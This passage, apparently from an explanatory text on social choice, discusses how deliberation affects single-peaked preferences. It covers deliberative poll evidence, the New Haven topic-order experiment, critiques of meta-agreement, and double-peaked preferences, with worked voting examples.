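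On the issues where List and colleagues tested factual knowledge, participants' average share of correct answers rose by 22 percentage points. The researchers split the participants by how much they knew at the end. Proximity to single-peakedness rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the less informed, and the better informed had the larger increase on all ten issues with enough data. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the less informed.

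This fits the idea that learning helps people organise their preferences, but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned participants to be well informed. People who learn more facts in a weekend may also be better at giving consistent answers to ranking questions.

The design has other limits. People chose whether to attend, and most of the polls had no comparison group. In the Australian poll, which did have one, the researchers re-interviewed 227 people from the original sample who had stayed at home, and found the same best-fitting axis and Condorcet winner as before. Margins of error are also uncertain, because the calculation picks the best axis separately before and after the weekend.

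All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, even where fewer than a quarter of participants fit the best axis. The polls show preferences moving closer to single-peakedness, which makes cycles less likely, but no issue had a cycle at the top even before discussion.

### An experiment in New Haven

Comparing people before and after a deliberative weekend doesn't show which part of the experience changed them. It might have been reading the briefing materials at home or talking to their families. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues addressed this by varying the order of the topics in the New Haven poll.

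The 132 participants met in 16 small groups. The researchers randomly chose eight groups to discuss the airport before tax sharing, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the questions before the weekend, after the first topic and at the end. If discussion matters, preferences on tax sharing should change most while a group is discussing it.

| Proximity | Before | After first topic | At the end |
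|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, groups that discussed it first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tax sharing, groups that discussed it second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport, groups that discussed it first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport, groups that discussed it second | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

This happened for tax sharing. Proximity rose by 0.31 in the groups that discussed tax sharing first, but by only 0.07 in the groups that discussed the airport first. It then rose by 0.21 in the airport-first groups when they discussed tax sharing, and barely changed in the other groups. The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.06, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

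Knowledge followed the same pattern. After the first topic, the share of correct answers about tax sharing had risen by 40 percentage points in the groups that had discussed it and by 6 points in the others.

Discussing the airport made little difference. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles about expanding the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport and had less left to work out.

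The tax-sharing options also had an obvious order, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. This issue had the largest increase in single-peakedness of the thirteen that List and colleagues studied. The experiment is good evidence that discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peaked when a natural axis exists and few people have thought about the issue. It is much weaker evidence about issues where people must first invent an axis.

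### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

List and colleagues explain the increase by "meta-agreement", which means agreeing on what the options differ about, without agreeing on which is best. It comes about in three steps:

1. People focus on the same underlying issue. In a discussion of electricity, this might be the trade-off between low cost and a clean environment.
2. They put the options in the same order on it. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and costs more, and wind is cleaner still and costs more again.
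3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks the options wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind. Their rankings are opposite, but they agree that the options lie along a single dimension with gas in the middle.

High proximity doesn't prove that this has happened, because people might just copy the rankings of politicians they support, as List and colleagues acknowledge. If the politicians' rankings fit one axis, their followers' rankings will too, even if the followers have never thought about the axis. But proximity increased more among well-informed participants, which is evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation.

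Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement is very demanding and inhospitable to pluralism once we spell out all the assumptions it needs. They are responding to supporters who recommend it because it seems easier to reach than full agreement and leaves room for different values.

They distinguish between an axis that is only an order of the options and an axis that is an issue people have in mind. For example, three policies on religious schools (banning them, allowing private ones, and paying for them with public money) can be ordered by how much religious education each makes available. Two people could accept that description of the order and still disagree about whether availability is what matters.

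For example, someone who cares mainly about equality between rich and poor might rank private religious schools last, below both a ban and public funding, because only richer families can afford them. This ranking isn't single-peaked on the axis of availability, even though the person places the policies on that axis in the same order as everyone else. To make everyone's ranking fit, discussion would have to persuade this person to judge the policies by availability instead of equality. That is more than agreeing on a description, and it could mean giving up a deeply held value.

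The objection is strong against the idea that everyone should reach meta-agreement, but weaker against the poll results, which show only that more people fit a common axis after discussion. Avoiding a cycle rarely requires everyone to fit the axis, and the participants who still didn't fit it were free to keep their own reasons.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated people who change their rankings in response to one another. Discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, which allow a voter several equally good favourites next to each other on the axis. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that this version of single-peakedness is the one that matters when people can be indifferent between options, and that the usual story about meta-agreement doesn't explain how groups reach it.

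When the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, discussion tended to create incoherent majority preferences instead of removing them, whether or not people reached meta-agreement. This result comes from a computer model, so we can't use it to estimate how often real discussions have this effect. But deliberative polls have moderators, balanced materials and randomly sampled participants, all of which should help people take other views seriously. An argument between committed opponents may not.

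### When people want something done

Voters can also have a good reason for ranking the middle option last. The political scientist Patrick Egan studied issues on which people think current policy is failing and both the left and the right offer credible alternatives. In his national surveys, he found that many Americans just want the government to "do something" and prefer both the liberal and the conservative policy to the moderate status quo. Egan calls these preferences double-peaked because they are high at both ends of the left-right axis and low in the middle.

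Double-peaked preferences were less common on issues where people disagree about the goal. Nearly everyone wants children to learn to read, so a voter who thinks the schools are failing may welcome any serious plan. It is harder to imagine someone who wants abortion to be either much easier or much harder to get, as long as the law changes. Egan also found that double-peaked preferences became more common when outside events made people more worried about a problem.

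Suppose 100 voters have to decide what to do about failing schools. The liberal plan is to hire more teachers, and the conservative plan is to give parents vouchers for private schools.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| teachers, vouchers, status quo | 40 |
| vouchers, teachers, status quo | 35 |
| status quo, teachers, vouchers | 13 |
| status quo, vouchers, teachers | 12 |

On the left-right axis, 40 voters have their ideal point on the left, 25 in the middle and 35 on the right. The voters in the middle, who include the median voter, most want the status quo. If preferences were single-peaked, the status quo would beat both plans, but it loses to each of them by 75 votes to 25. The liberal plan also beats vouchers by 53 to 47, so it is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle.

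Whether preferences are single-peaked matters a great deal when one person controls the proposal. If they are, majorities can't prefer both a move to the left and a move to the right to the same status quo, because some voter would belong to both majorities and rank the middle option last, which single-peaked preferences rule out. In the schools example, a setter can pass whichever plan he or she prefers, and the public will seem to have chosen that plan's direction even though it only chose to change the status quo.

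The same reasoning lets us detect double-peaked preferences in ordinary polls, even if they don't ask anyone for a full ranking. If 60% of people prefer a liberal plan to the status quo and 55% prefer a conservative plan, at least 15% must prefer both plans to the status quo.

Double-peaked preferences aren't common on every issue. On the best-fitting axis for the New Haven airport, keeping the current service fell between expanding it and ending it. By the end of the weekend, 81% of participants fit this axis. The other 19% include everyone who ranked the current service last, plus anyone who didn't fit because of ties. So at most about a fifth of participants preferred both expanding and ending the service to keeping it as it was.

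### Would a different axis help?

Preferences with two peaks on the left-right axis may have only one peak on another axis. In the schools example, only 25 of the 100 voters have single-peaked preferences on the left-right axis. If we move the status quo to one end, so that the order is vouchers, teachers, status quo, 88 of them do. The median voter on this axis most wants more teachers, which is also the Condorcet winner. In Australia's vote on its head of state, both before and after discussion, the best-fitting axis also had the status quo, the Queen, at one end and the two kinds of president next to each other.

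But the new axis is harder to interpret because it puts the liberal plan between the conservative plan and no change, which is not a left-right order. It also doesn't fit the rankings of the 12 voters who put more teachers last.

On many issues, some people rank the conservative plan last, others the liberal plan, and others doing nothing, so no axis makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. If the three groups are about equally large, even the best axis fails for about a third of voters. The library council has this problem because member 3's ranking is double-peaked.

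We could describe these voters better with two axes, one for left and right and one for how much they want the government to act. This may be closer to how they think about the problem. But with two axes there is usually no median position that can defeat every alternative, so Black's guarantee would still not hold.
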